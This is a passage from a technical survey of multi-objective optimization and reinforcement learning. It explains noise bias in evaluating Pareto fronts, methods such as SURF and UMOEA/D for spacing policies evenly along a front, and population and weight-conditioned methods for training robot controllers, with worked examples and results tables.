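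*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same bias in language models for a single objective. It had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. The final score exceeded the accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias in the reported gain on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Errors of that size could easily put two neighbouring policies on a front in the wrong order.

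With several objectives, fresh data can change which policies are on the front as well as their scores. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) trained models to classify credit risks, with precision and recall as the objectives. They tried up to 500 random settings for each type of model and used validation data to find the front. When they scored the models on that front on test data, some dominated others. Dropping the dominated models at that point would be cheating, because a user choosing from the validation scores might have picked one.

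Their solution is to report two test fronts. The *optimistic* front keeps the chosen models that no other chosen model dominates on the test data. The *pessimistic* front keeps those that dominate none of the others, as if users had been unlucky. For random forests, the hypervolumes were:

| Settings tried | Validation | Optimistic test | Pessimistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
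| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Extending the search from 200 to 500 settings raised the validation score but made the pessimistic case worse. After 200 settings, the random forest's pessimistic hypervolume was higher than the linear model's optimistic one, so the forest was better by this measure. After 500, the two models' ranges overlapped, and neither was clearly better.

Branke separates three errors that noise can cause. A good policy can be left off the list because it seems dominated, a dominated policy can be included, and a user can choose the wrong policy from a correct list because the measured scores are wrong. Many studies of noisy optimization evaluate the list by its policies' true scores, which misses the third error. Branke instead simulates users who choose by the measured scores, then judges each choice by its true scores.

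The two approaches can give opposite results. Branke added increasing noise to a fixed set of solutions and scored them with IGD⁺, a version of IGD that counts only shortfalls, so lower values are better. As the noise increased, IGD⁺ calculated from the noisy scores fell from 6.42 to 4.23, an apparent improvement, while the corrected version rose from 6.44 to 8.32. A lab that reports the uncorrected measure on noisy scores could therefore appear to do better by evaluating its models less carefully.

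The correction requires the true scores, which are available for artificial test problems but not for a language model's helpfulness. Developers can approximate them by finalizing the list of policies first and then rescoring every policy on it with fresh prompts. This shows the effect of luck in the evaluation, but to show the effect of luck in training, they also have to repeat the training runs with new random seeds and report the spread at each weight. Keeping only the best of three seeds would reintroduce the bias, raising the expected score by about 0.85 standard deviations even if all three runs were equally good.

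## Which methods spread points evenly along a front?

SURF (Jiang and colleagues) and UMOEA/D (Zhang and colleagues) aim for equal distances between neighbouring points on a front. Each runs an ordinary solver at several weights, learns how the weights map to results, and uses that map to choose better weights. Other methods even out a different quantity, such as the most any user could lose.

### SURF, step by step

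The target weights in SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front) are Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n from 0 to N, where Φ(w) is the fraction of the front covered by weight w. In a problem with a single decision, a developer can estimate the rewards from samples and calculate Φ from the speed formula. Jiang and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples.

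In other problems, SURF estimates Φ while it trains the policies:

1. Start with the guess Φ₀(w) = w, which gives evenly spaced weights.
2. Train a policy at each weight Φₜ⁻¹(n/N), starting from the corresponding policy of the previous round.
3. Measure the straight-line distance between each pair of neighbouring reward vectors, and add up these distances from one end.
4. Divide the running totals by the full length, and draw a smooth rising curve through the results. This is the new estimate, Φ̃ₜ.
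5. Mix the new estimate with the old one: Φₜ₊₁ = αΦ̃ₜ + (1 − α)Φₜ. The damping factor α limits how far a single round can move the weights.
6. Read the next weights from Φₜ₊₁ and return to step 2.

We can work through one round with the two-response prompt, where five evenly spaced weights left almost all of the front uncovered at β = 0.1.

| Weight on the first objective | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
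|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first response | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Distance from the previous point | – | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Fraction of the total distance | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 1 |

The weights from 0 to 0.25 cover less than 1% of the front, and those from 0.25 to 0.5 cover 49%. For simplicity, we join the fractions with straight lines instead of a smooth curve. The new estimate reaches 25% of the front at a weight of about 0.373.

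Damping makes the move smaller. With α = 0.5, the value at weight 0.25 becomes the average of 0.007 and the original guess of 0.25, which is 0.128. The value at weight 0.5 stays at 0.5. A straight line between these two values reaches 0.25 at a weight of about 0.332, so the next five weights are 0, 0.332, 0.5, 0.668 and 1.

Training at 0.332 gives the first response 3.3% of the time, still far short of the target of 25%. Further rounds bring it closer:

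| Updates | Second weight | Probability of the first response | Largest gap / smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.007 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.332 | 0.033 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.087 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.146 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.435 | 0.214 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.442 | 0.238 | 1.1 |

The exact answer is about 0.445. The first update is well below this because five points show only that the result moves a long way somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5. Each later round places a weight inside that interval, which narrows down where the movement happens.

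### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem bounds a combination of the largest error in Φ and the largest training error, where the training error is multiplied by a factor that grows with N. Each round multiplies this combined error by at most 1 − α/4, until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N². With α = 0.3, this factor is 0.925, so halving the error could take about nine rounds. The floor exists because straight lines between a few points only approximate a curve, and doubling the number of segments cuts it to about a quarter.

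The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- There are exactly two objectives.
- The policies have an equivalent description in which both objectives are smooth and strongly concave. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the state-action frequencies provide one.
- The same constraints bind at every weight, and the objectives conflict at every weight.
- The damping factor is at most 0.5, and N is large enough for how unevenly the result moves.
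- Each round of training brings every policy closer to the best one for its weight, by a factor that becomes more demanding as N grows.

The last assumption is hard to check for a neural network. The second can also fail if the network can't represent every policy, so the theorem doesn't cover most language-model training.

The restriction to two objectives comes from the geometry. Along a curve, "30% of the way" identifies one point and therefore one weight, but on a surface many points can have 30% of the area on one side. Jiang and colleagues define a version of Φ based on area but give no algorithm for it.

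They also tested the theorem by keeping the front fixed and varying how unevenly the weights moved along it. The error of the first estimate grew roughly in proportion to their measure of unevenness, but the final error hardly depended on it. So greater unevenness may require more rounds without making the final spacing worse. In theory, the method takes only about log N times as much computation as training at evenly spaced weights to the same accuracy.

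### Learning the map with a network

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need to order points along a curve by working with the distances between all pairs. Their method, UMOEA/D, extends an evolutionary algorithm called MOEA/D, which keeps one candidate solution for each weight vector and improves the candidates by combining and mutating them. It judges them with Chebyshev scoring. UMOEA/D repeats three steps:

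1. Run MOEA/D at the current weight vectors and record the reward vector that each one reaches.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward vector from the weights. This takes less than a second.
3. Use gradient ascent to adjust the weights until the smallest distance between any two predicted reward vectors is as large as possible.

In the two-response example, step 3 with a perfect network would choose five weights of about 0, 0.445, 0.5, 0.555 and 1, which are the same weights that SURF approaches.

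Earlier methods trained a network to output a whole design for each weight vector. The UMOEA/D network outputs only one number per objective, so it can stay small even when a design has thousands of parameters. It takes angles as input instead of weights, which simplifies the search because each angle can vary freely between 0° and 90°, whereas weights must sum to one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that maximizing the smallest distance between points gives even coverage in the limit. As the number of points grows, the share of points in any part of a connected front approaches that part's share of the total length or area. This result applies to the best possible set of points, which UMOEA/D searches for on the network's approximation of the front. They bound the network's average error, but the algorithm can still return a worse set.

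UMOEA/D was tested on standard problems and engineering designs with up to four objectives. On a rocket injector problem with three objectives, the smallest distance between any two of its designs averaged 0.048 over five runs. The next-best method, which maximizes hypervolume, reached 0.029. MOEA/D with fixed weights scored 0.000 because it produced duplicate designs. Duplicates are common in real problems because many weight vectors point in directions that miss the front. Hypervolume barely reflected the improvement in spacing, at 1.111 for UMOEA/D and 1.115 for the highest-scoring method.

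On a problem with four objectives, designing a car's side-impact protection, the smallest distance between any two of UMOEA/D's designs was only 0.006, though that was still the best of the methods tested. Zhang and colleagues had rescaled the front to run from 0 to 1, so at least two of the designs were almost identical. UMOEA/D took about 2.5 minutes per thousand generations, compared with 24 minutes for the hypervolume method that came second on smallest distance.

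UMOD, a related method from some of the same researchers, also fits a model of the front and maximizes the smallest predicted distance. Jiang and colleagues point out that if many weights give nearly the same result, the model learns little about the stretches in between, and its next choice of weights may not improve much.

### Normal-boundary intersection

Das and Dennis proposed *normal-boundary intersection* in 1998. The method draws a straight line between the two ends of the front and marks evenly spaced points on it. From each point, it moves at right angles to the line, towards better scores, until it reaches the limit of what is achievable.

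Normal-boundary intersection spaces the points evenly along the line between the front's ends. The spacing along the front itself is wider where the front is steeply tilted relative to that line. On a quarter-circle, five marks on the line give points whose largest gap is 1.17 times the smallest, compared with 1.4 for five evenly spaced weights. On the stretched front (10 cos θ, sin θ), the ratio is 1.01, compared with about 280 for evenly spaced weights.

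The method can also reach points on stretches of the front that bend inward. But it adds a constraint to every run, since the result must stay on that run's perpendicular. This is awkward in reinforcement learning, where maximizing a reward is much easier than forcing two average scores to satisfy an equation.

With three objectives, the line becomes a triangle with corners at the three single-objective optima, and its perpendiculars can miss part of the front. For example, if the front is an eighth of a sphere, no perpendicular from the triangle reaches (0.71, 0.71, 0).

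### Spreading value and regret

Some methods don't try to equalize distances at all. They look for weights where another policy could most improve the weighted sum. The five assistants show how this works if we suppose that a developer hasn't seen them yet, but can train the best one for any helpfulness weight w:

1. Training at w = 0 and w = 1 finds A, with a weighted sum of 9, and D, with 8.
2. The weighted sums of A and D, 9 − 7w and 5 + 3w, tie at w = 0.4, where both equal 6.2.
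3. A graph of the best achievable weighted sum against w can't rise above a straight line between two of its points. The line from 9 at w = 0 to 8 at w = 1 has a height of 8.6 at w = 0.4, so a user with that weight could be missing at most 2.4 points.
4. Training at w = 0.4 finds B, which scores 6.8. The user was actually missing 0.6 points.
5. B ties with A at w = 0.25 and with D at w = 0.5. The same calculation limits the remaining losses to 0.375 and 0.5. Training at these two weights finds nothing better, so A, B and D are enough for anyone whose preferences are a weighted sum.

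*Optimistic linear support* chooses weights in roughly this way. It is "optimistic" because it next tries the weights where the possible gain in value is largest. It is designed to find the supported points and doesn't control their spacing, so two neighbouring policies can be almost identical or very far apart.

The greedy method of Botros and colleagues uses the same kind of bound to reduce *regret*, the difference between the best weighted sum achievable for a user and the best in the sample. With more than two objectives, it divides the space of weights into regions and solves a small linear program to bound the worst regret in each. It trains next at the worst weight vector it finds, splits the region containing it, and repeats. The largest remaining bound applies to every possible weight vector, so a developer can stop once it falls below a chosen tolerance.

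In their robot-planning experiments with three objectives, 13 weight vectors chosen this way gave an average worst-case regret of 0.07, compared with 0.65 for 13 chosen uniformly. With four objectives and 14 weight vectors, the average was 0.10, compared with 0.48 for vectors chosen uniformly.

These bounds require an exact solver, which neural-network training usually isn't. Botros and colleagues tested their method with an inexact solver by planning routes for 20 vehicles, using a heuristic that finds good routes but not always the best. Their basic method stopped making progress after three rounds, and uniformly chosen weights eventually beat it. A revised version stores every solution it has found and assigns each weight vector the best of them. With the stronger of two heuristics, it needed seven solutions to match the results of 22 uniformly chosen weights. But Botros and colleagues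 warn that uniform weights can be the safer choice when the solver is unreliable.

### Spreading probability

Sometimes nobody can test new candidates. A materials laboratory, for instance, may have only a fixed list of past designs and their scores. *ParetoTransport* (Holly, Hochreiter and Zellinger, 2026) uses such a list to train a generative model that turns random noise into plausible new designs, then steers the model's output so that the designs' scores move towards the front and spread along it.

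ParetoTransport aims for a uniform probability distribution over the front. It measures progress by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It starts from the scores of the best designs in the data. During generation, it keeps new designs close to the current target distribution while pushing them in the perpendicular direction used in normal-boundary intersection. It then updates the target by moving probability from crowded areas to sparse ones.

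Independent random draws from a uniform distribution still leave clusters and gaps, so spreading probability evenly doesn't guarantee evenly spaced points. ParetoTransport reduces this problem by moving all 256 of its designs together.

Holly and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm approaches the front at an exponential rate. However, if the starting data is unevenly spread when projected onto the front, that unevenness can remain. The proof also assumes perfect matching and a known direction to the front, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

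Across 24 datasets, ParetoTransport had the best average rank on Wasserstein distance in all three families of problems, but it ranked third on hypervolume on the engineering problems. In one family, using only the component that pushes points towards the front raised hypervolume but slightly worsened the Wasserstein distance, by 0.029. Using it together with the component that matches the target distribution reduced the distance by 0.113 from a starting value of 0.374.

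### SURF's experiments

Jiang and colleagues compared SURF with evenly spaced weights, optimistic linear support, UMOD and *parameter averaging*, which trains a policy for each end of the front and blends their parameters to get the policies in between. They gave every method except parameter averaging the same total number of training steps.

The first test was *deep-sea treasure*, which trades treasure against travel time. A submarine moves through a grid one cell at a time until it reaches a treasure. Each move subtracts one point from the time score, and the treasure's value is the other score. A KL penalty keeps the submarine's movements partly random, so its average scores can vary continuously between treasures. Each method produced 16 policies, and SURF ran for 30 rounds with α = 0.3.

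| Method | Hypervolume (thousandths) | IGD (hundredths) | Largest gap / smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced weights | 1.83 | 4.51 | 17.16 |
| Optimistic linear support | 3.69 | 0.41 | 26.85 |
| Parameter averaging | 3.10 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| UMOD | 3.85 | 0.23 | 2.41 |
| SURF | 3.87 | 0.21 | 1.45 |

SURF cut the gap ratio from 17.16 with evenly spaced weights to 1.45 and roughly doubled the hypervolume. When the team trained six policies with each method, evenly spaced weights produced several almost identical routes, while SURF's routes changed gradually from seeking valuable treasure to making short trips.

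But optimistic linear support also doubled the hypervolume, despite having the worst gap ratio in the table, so the doubling isn't evidence that even spacing itself is so valuable. Evenly spaced weights did badly because most of their policies were nearly duplicates, and any method that avoided this gained a lot. Parameter averaging has the opposite problem, since its points are almost perfectly spaced but lie on a curve below the front.

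The IGD comparison may slightly favour SURF, because the team used a 101-point SURF run as the reference front. That can't explain a 21-fold improvement over evenly spaced weights, but it makes the small lead over UMOD less convincing.

The problem satisfied the theorem's assumptions at all 1,001 weights tested, though only just. The proof requires the submarine to visit every cell, and at one weight it spent only about a hundred-millionth of its time in the least-visited cell.

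In *Fishwood*, the fishing and wood-collecting task, evenly spaced weights already worked well. SURF lowered the gap ratio from 1.75 to 1.12 but didn't improve hypervolume (0.239, compared with 0.240 for evenly spaced weights). A developer with a front like this would gain little from the extra rounds.

*Mountain car* is a harder control task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. One objective penalizes every time step, and the other penalizes pushing in one direction. The team ran each method eight times, training neural networks at six weights in each run. The average gap ratio fell from 75 with evenly spaced weights to 3.75 with SURF, although both figures varied a lot between runs. Average hypervolume rose from 890 to 1,110, with standard deviations of 270 and 230. That difference is about 1.8 standard errors, which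 is encouraging but not conclusive.

The last experiment trained a language model of about 0.5 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization task, with rewards for quality and factual accuracy. The team first trained a shared starting model for ten passes through the prompts, with the two rewards weighted equally. The baseline trained this model for 12 more passes at each of six evenly spaced weights. SURF started from those runs after five passes and adjusted the four middle weights over seven rounds of one pass each, so each policy had 12 passes of further training under both methods.

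| Measure | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |
| Coefficient of variation of the gaps | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Largest gap / smallest gap | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

The standard deviation of SURF's gap ratio is larger than its mean. The team calculated each measure on ten batches of only 64 prompts, and a single gap that looks very short by chance can make a batch's ratio very large. For example, nine batches with ratios near 1.2 and one near 18 would give roughly the reported mean and standard deviation. The coefficient of variation is more reliable here because it uses all the gaps, and it also shows a clear improvement.

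These errors measure only variation between evaluation batches. The team trained one model per weight, so the results don't show how much the spacing would change with new random seeds. The evaluation and training prompts came from the same set. The team also left out UMOD and optimistic linear support because of the cost, so the experiment can't show whether SURF beats other adaptive methods on language models.

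Noise can also distort SURF's choice of weights. If each measured score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, two identical policies will appear to be about 1.8σ apart on average. SURF would count this gap as progress along the front and could leave too many weights where the results bunch together. Jiang and colleagues reduced the noise by taking moving averages of the training rewards. Scoring the policies on more prompts in each round would also help.

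SURF can also use Chebyshev scoring, although the theorem doesn't cover it. On ZDT2, whose front bends inward, adjusting 16 Chebyshev weights reduced the gap ratio from 1.66 to 1.00. IGD barely changed, from 0.0250 to 0.0246. Once a sample is reasonably well spread, making the gaps exactly equal improves coverage very little.

### Do users want even spacing?

Even spacing covers every part of the front equally, whether or not anyone wants the policies there. Suppose the front is a straight line of mixtures between (10, 0) and (0, 10). For someone whose preferences are a weighted sum of the two objectives, one of the ends is always at least as good as any mixture. Adding three evenly spaced policies between the ends would take three training runs without giving that person a better option.

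For a user who cares about the smaller of the two average rewards, the ends are worth 0 and the midpoint is worth 5. Training the midpoint wouldn't reduce weighted-sum regret, so a method that minimizes that regret could leave it out, while an evenly spaced sample of three or five policies would include it. So the objection holds for users with known, weighted-sum preferences, but even spacing is more useful when the developer doesn't know how people will judge the options.

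If developers know roughly which compromises people want, they can replace SURF's evenly spaced positions n/N with any target positions between 0 and 1. In the two-response example, policies 10%, 20% and 30% of the way along the front need weights of about 0.390, 0.431 and 0.458. The same estimate of Φ gives both these weights and the weights for evenly spaced policies.

However, these targets are fractions of the front's length, which isn't how most people think about their preferences. A hospital might require harmlessness of at least 95%, but nobody can convert that into a position before tracing the front. The fractions also depend on the units of the objectives, because all distances along a front do. Jiang and colleagues offer target positions as an option, but all their experiments used even spacing.

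Botros and colleagues tested a method that uses a probability distribution over the weights users are likely to have. It multiplies the regret bound for each region by the probability that a user's weights fall in it. With three objectives and eight weight vectors, the largest probability-weighted regret averaged 0.10, compared with 0.18 when the method ignored the distribution. Drawing the weights directly from the distribution did worse than either, at 0.23, because the samples clustered around the most common preferences and missed useful alternatives nearby.

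Such a distribution can be wrong, and a sample built around it would then omit the policies that could have revealed the mistake. A cautious developer could first train a small, evenly spaced set of policies, let people see the whole range, and then add more near the ones they choose.

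## How does reinforcement learning find a whole front of policies?

Every point on a front is a policy, and training one robot controller can take hundreds of thousands of simulated time steps. Repeating that for every weight vector is slow, so researchers look for ways to share training across weight vectors. One approach keeps a *population* of policies and makes new ones by training old ones further. Another trains a single *weight-conditioned policy*, a network that takes the weight vector as an extra input and changes its behaviour accordingly. Researchers mostly test both on simulated robots, with objectives such as running fast and using little energy.

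### One training step of each

A typical step for a population looks like this:

1. Pick a few policies from the population.
2. Let each one control the robot, and record the reward vector at every time step.
3. Use the records to estimate one *gradient* per objective, which is the change to the network's parameters that raises that objective fastest.
4. Combine the gradients using a weight vector, and move the parameters a little in that direction.
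5. After several rounds of this, measure the new policy's reward vector. Store the policy unless a stored one dominates it, and delete any that it dominates.

A weight-conditioned policy usually comes with a second network. The *actor* chooses the actions, and the *critic* predicts the total future reward on each objective. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, train the pair as follows:

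1. Choose random weights and let the actor control the robot with them for one episode. Save each state, action, reward vector and next state in a store called the *replay buffer*.
2. Draw a batch of old experience from the buffer and a fresh random weight vector w.
3. Move the critic's prediction Q(s, a, w) towards r + γQ(s′, a′, w), where a′ is the action the actor would now take in the next state s′. (A small extra term rewards randomness.)
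4. Use w to turn the critic's predictions into a single score, and adjust the actor to raise it.

| | Population | Weight-conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Often fresh for every update | Old experience serves many weights |
| Memory | One network per stored policy | One actor and one critic |
| Serving a new weight vector | Look up the best stored policy | Feed in the weights |
| Typical failures | Gaps in the front; too little training per policy | Dominated results at some weights; updates for different weights interfere |

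Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested a weight-conditioned method called Q-Pensieve on a four-legged robot with three objectives, using weights in steps of 0.1. At most of those weights, the network's behaviour was dominated by its own behaviour at another weight. A developer could avoid part of this problem by testing the network at many weights in advance and looking up the best result for each user, as one would with a population of policies.

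### PA2D-MORL

Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, keep a population and let each policy's own gradients determine the weights. If g₁, …, gₘ are the gradients for the m objectives, the method finds the non-negative weights α₁, …, αₘ, summing to one, that make the combined gradient

α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ

as short as possible. Unless its length is zero, a small enough step in this direction improves every objective.

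Suppose a policy has only two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 0) for speed and (−2, 2) for energy saving. Equal weights give the direction (1, 1), which raises speed at a rate of 4 but doesn't improve energy saving. The shortest combination has weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and gives the direction (0.4, 1.2), which raises both objectives at a rate of 1.6. If the shortest combination is one of the original gradients, both objectives still rise, but not necessarily at the same rate.

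MGDA, one of the optimizers that failed to beat fixed weights in the translation experiments, uses the same calculation. The calculation moves a policy towards the front but doesn't control where on the front it ends up, so PA2D-MORL needs a separate way to spread its policies out.

It divides objective space into sectors, like slices of a pie centred on a reference point that every policy dominates. In each sector, it ranks the policies by their distance from that point and picks one of the best at random. With three equal sectors around (0, 0), policies at (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7) would fall in different sectors. A policy at (5, 5) would rank behind (6, 6) in the middle sector, but neither would be ranked against (9, 2). The random choice helps the search avoid getting stuck when the top policy in a sector has stopped improving.

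After a third of the training, half of the update slots go to filling gaps:

1. Find each stored policy's nearest neighbour.
2. Select the pairs that are farthest apart.
3. Train the two policies in each pair in opposite directions, to cover the space between them.
4. Train the best policy on each objective further on that objective alone, which extends the ends of the front.

The nearest-neighbour search can miss a large gap between two clusters. If policies sit at positions 0, 0.1, 5 and 5.1 along a front, each has a neighbour only 0.1 away, so the search never pairs 0.1 with 5.

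Hu and Luo ran each method six times on seven robot tasks, six with two objectives and one with three. PA2D-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all seven. Its lead over PGMORL, an earlier population method that predicts which policies will improve most, ranged from 0.1% on a "half-cheetah" running task to 24% on a swimming task.

Gap-filling accounted for much of the improvement. On the humanoid robot, removing it cut the hypervolume from 51.2 to 42.9. However, this test removed both the training that extends the ends of the front and the training that fills its middle, so it can't separate their effects.

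### A misleading measure of gaps

These papers also report *sparsity*, where lower is supposed to be better. With two objectives, it is the average squared distance between neighbouring policies. The sample (1, 9), (2, 8), (5, 5) and (9, 1) has a sparsity of 17.3. Three nearly identical policies at (5, 5), (5.1, 4.9) and (5.2, 4.8) score 0.02, although they leave almost the whole front uncovered.

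Liu and colleagues point out that a method can get a good (low) sparsity score by finding only a few similar policies. On the two-objective version of the four-legged robot task, CAPQL, a weight-conditioned method, had about a ninth of their own method's sparsity but only about a third of its hypervolume.

Sparsity also depends on how many policies a method keeps. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit on stored policies from 20 to 200 for a hopping robot with three objectives, sparsity fell from 761 to 28, while hypervolume rose only from 2.03 to 2.29. Comparing the sparsity of a large population with that of a network tested at a few weights is therefore weak evidence of which one learned the better front.

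### Constrained steps from sparse areas

C-MORL, by Liu and colleagues, first trains a few policies, usually six, at fixed weights. It then finds sparse areas using *crowding distance*. For each policy, this measure takes the gap between the next lower and next higher scores in the population on each objective, divides it by the full range of scores on that objective, and adds up the results across objectives. C-MORL extends the policies with the largest crowding distances and always includes the best policy on each objective.

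To extend a policy, C-MORL raises one objective while limiting the losses on the others:

maximize Jₗ(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ 0.9 · Jᵢ(previous policy) for every other objective i.

From a policy at (6, 6), a step that raises the first objective must keep the second at 5.4 or above. If the second falls to 5.4, the floor for the next step is 4.86, and after ten such steps the second objective could be as low as 2.1. The floor limits how much the second objective can drop in each step, but not how much it can drop in total. The ε-constraint method instead fixes the minimum in advance. The rule assumes positive scores, because a policy scoring −10 would have a floor of −9, which it already fails to meet.

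C-MORL enforces the floors with a logarithmic penalty that becomes very large as a score approaches its minimum. C-MORL can raise speed while reducing energy saving, which PA2D-MORL's shared improvement direction is designed to avoid. PA2D-MORL is therefore better suited to moving poor policies toward the front, and C-MORL to moving good policies along the front into gaps.

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks with two to nine objectives. It had the highest average hypervolume on all ten, although its lead on the four-legged robot task with two objectives (3.13 against 3.10) was much smaller than the variation between runs. It also had the highest *expected utility*, the weighted sum of the objectives averaged over users with different weights, on nine of the ten.

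The evidence for choosing policies by crowding distance is weaker. In three runs with the three-objective version of that robot, choosing by crowding distance gave a hypervolume of 4.10 ± 0.14, compared with 3.91 ± 0.31 for choosing randomly. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that on some tasks the constrained steps fail to extend the front in certain directions.

With PA2D-MORL and C-MORL, a developer can't tell how much of the front is still missing. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by repeatedly ruling out regions of objective space. At each step, its method gives an upper bound on the distance to any point of the front that it hasn't found.

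### What Kubo and colleagues prove

A weight-conditioned policy has to learn how the best behaviour changes with the weights. This is difficult if a small change in the weights can make the best behaviour jump, as it does when a weighted sum is maximised over the straight line of mixtures between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

Kubo and colleagues avoid these jumps with a smoothed version of Chebyshev scoring. Their policy maximizes

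−τ · log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ(π)) / τ ),

where z is an ideal point at least as good as anything achievable, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. As τ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary Chebyshev scoring.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove three results about positive weights:

- Each weight vector has exactly one best reward vector, which lies on the front.
- Every point on the front is best for some weight vector.
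- If no weight falls below a fixed minimum, the distance between two results is at most a constant times the distance between their weight vectors.

On the line of mixtures, with z = (10, 10) and τ = 0.1, the best first reward is

10w + 0.1 · ln( w / (1 − w) ),

wherever this lies between 0 and 10. Changing w from 0.499 to 0.501 moves the first reward only from 4.99 to 5.01, instead of from one end of the line to the other.

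The third result rules out jumps, but it doesn't guarantee slow movement. The constant in the proof grows exponentially as τ shrinks. On the same line, with z = (11, 11), τ = 0.1 and no weight below 0.1, the constant is about 10⁵⁰, although the first reward changes by only about 12 or 13 points per unit of weight. The proof also establishes no minimum speed, so evenly spaced weights can give bunched results.

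Kubo and colleagues also give an algorithm, CMDPI, for finding the best policy at a given weight vector. Each round has three steps:

1. Measure the current policy's reward vector.
2. Use the slope of the smoothed score to set temporary weights, which favour objectives with large weighted shortfalls.
3. Improve the policy for those weights, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

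After k rounds, the policy's score provably falls short of the best by at most a constant divided by k. Unlike in RLHF, the reference policy for the KL penalty changes every round, so the penalty limits each step without changing the final result.

None of these proofs covers neural networks. In neural network experiments on eight tasks with two to six objectives, CMDPI had the best average hypervolume rank (1.75) of six methods and came first on three tasks. For the robot tasks, Kubo and colleagues kept the smoothed score but dropped the penalty for moving away from the previous policy because it was hard to stabilise, so those results don't test the full algorithm. This simpler version tied for the best average hypervolume rank among methods that learn only from real experience, and had the best rank among those that also train in a learned simulation.

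Their comparison also included C-MORL. Liu and colleagues had reported that C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on Minecart, a mining task with three objectives, but in the later comparison its hypervolume was 0.00, despite four times as many training steps. The papers used different settings and reference points, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a reversal this large suggests that poor tuning can distort these comparisons too.

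### Relabelling past experience

Lu, Herman and Yu proposed CAPQL alongside their 2023 convexity proof. It trains a weight-conditioned policy on a weighted sum of the objectives plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus curves the flat faces of the front, much as a KL penalty does. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, criticize CAPQL for pairing each piece of experience only with the weights used to collect it.

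This wastes data, because the robot's movements and reward vector would be the same whatever weights we apply afterwards. A time step with rewards (2, −1) is worth 1.1 if the first objective has weight 0.7, and 0.2 if it has weight 0.4. *Hindsight preference replay* stores extra copies of each time step with different weights, which it chooses in two ways:

- *Nearby weights.* During the episode, it draws random weights centred on the original ones. At the middle of the three settings tried, an original weight of 0.7 would typically change by about 0.1.
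- *Weights that match the outcome.* After the episode, it gives more weight to the objectives on which the robot scored well, as if the robot had been aiming for that result.

The outcome rule depends heavily on units and signs. It passes each total through a function that turns negative numbers into values near zero, so if an episode scored 100 points for speed and −20 for energy use, the rule would put almost all the weight on speed. Shianifar and colleagues can reduce this effect by mixing in the original weights or by rejecting new weights that fit the outcome poorly.

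One experiment compared CAPQL with and without relabelling on six two-objective robot tasks. Each method ran five times per task, for 300,000 time steps per run.

| Robot | Hypervolume, CAPQL (millions) | Hypervolume, with relabelling | p-value | Sparsity, CAPQL | Sparsity, with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.52 | 9.63 | 0.0009 | 120 | 487 |
| Walker | 1.33 | 2.99 | 0.0079 | 2,295 | 514 |
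| Ant | 3.23 | 4.54 | 0.0060 | 266 | 654 |
| Hopper | 4.75 | 7.20 | 0.075 | 85 | 296 |
| Swimmer | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.29 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 8.72 | 5.99 | 0.035 | 416 | 536 |

Average hypervolume rose on five of the six tasks, but the evidence is strong for only three: the humanoid, walker and ant. Those three results would also meet a stricter significance threshold of 0.0083, which corrects for making six comparisons. Expected utility rose on four tasks, with a fivefold increase on the humanoid, and barely changed on the swimmer and half-cheetah.

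On the half-cheetah, relabelling reduced the hypervolume, and CAPQL reached further towards one end of the front. Shianifar and colleagues suggest that aggressive relabelling doesn't suit that task's rewards. The signs of the rewards alone can't explain the drop, because the walker and humanoid also trade speed against a control cost, and both improved with relabelling.

The gains from relabelling may not extend to every weight-conditioned method. Kubo and colleagues' training procedure already pairs old experience with fresh weights at every update, so relabelling would probably help it less.

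### Extending a front or filling it in

On the humanoid, ant and hopper, relabelling extended the front but left the points further apart, with sparsity rising by a factor of 2.5 to 4.1. Shianifar and colleagues attribute this to the fixed training budget, since reaching new parts of a front and filling in the known parts are different goals. But the two goals don't always conflict. On the walker, hypervolume more than doubled while sparsity fell by 78%.

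Coverage can improve even as sparsity rises. Suppose a front is 8 units long, and a network tested at five weights gives points at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. After more training, the same weights give points at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Sparsity rises from 1 to 4, but the covering distance falls from 4 to 1.

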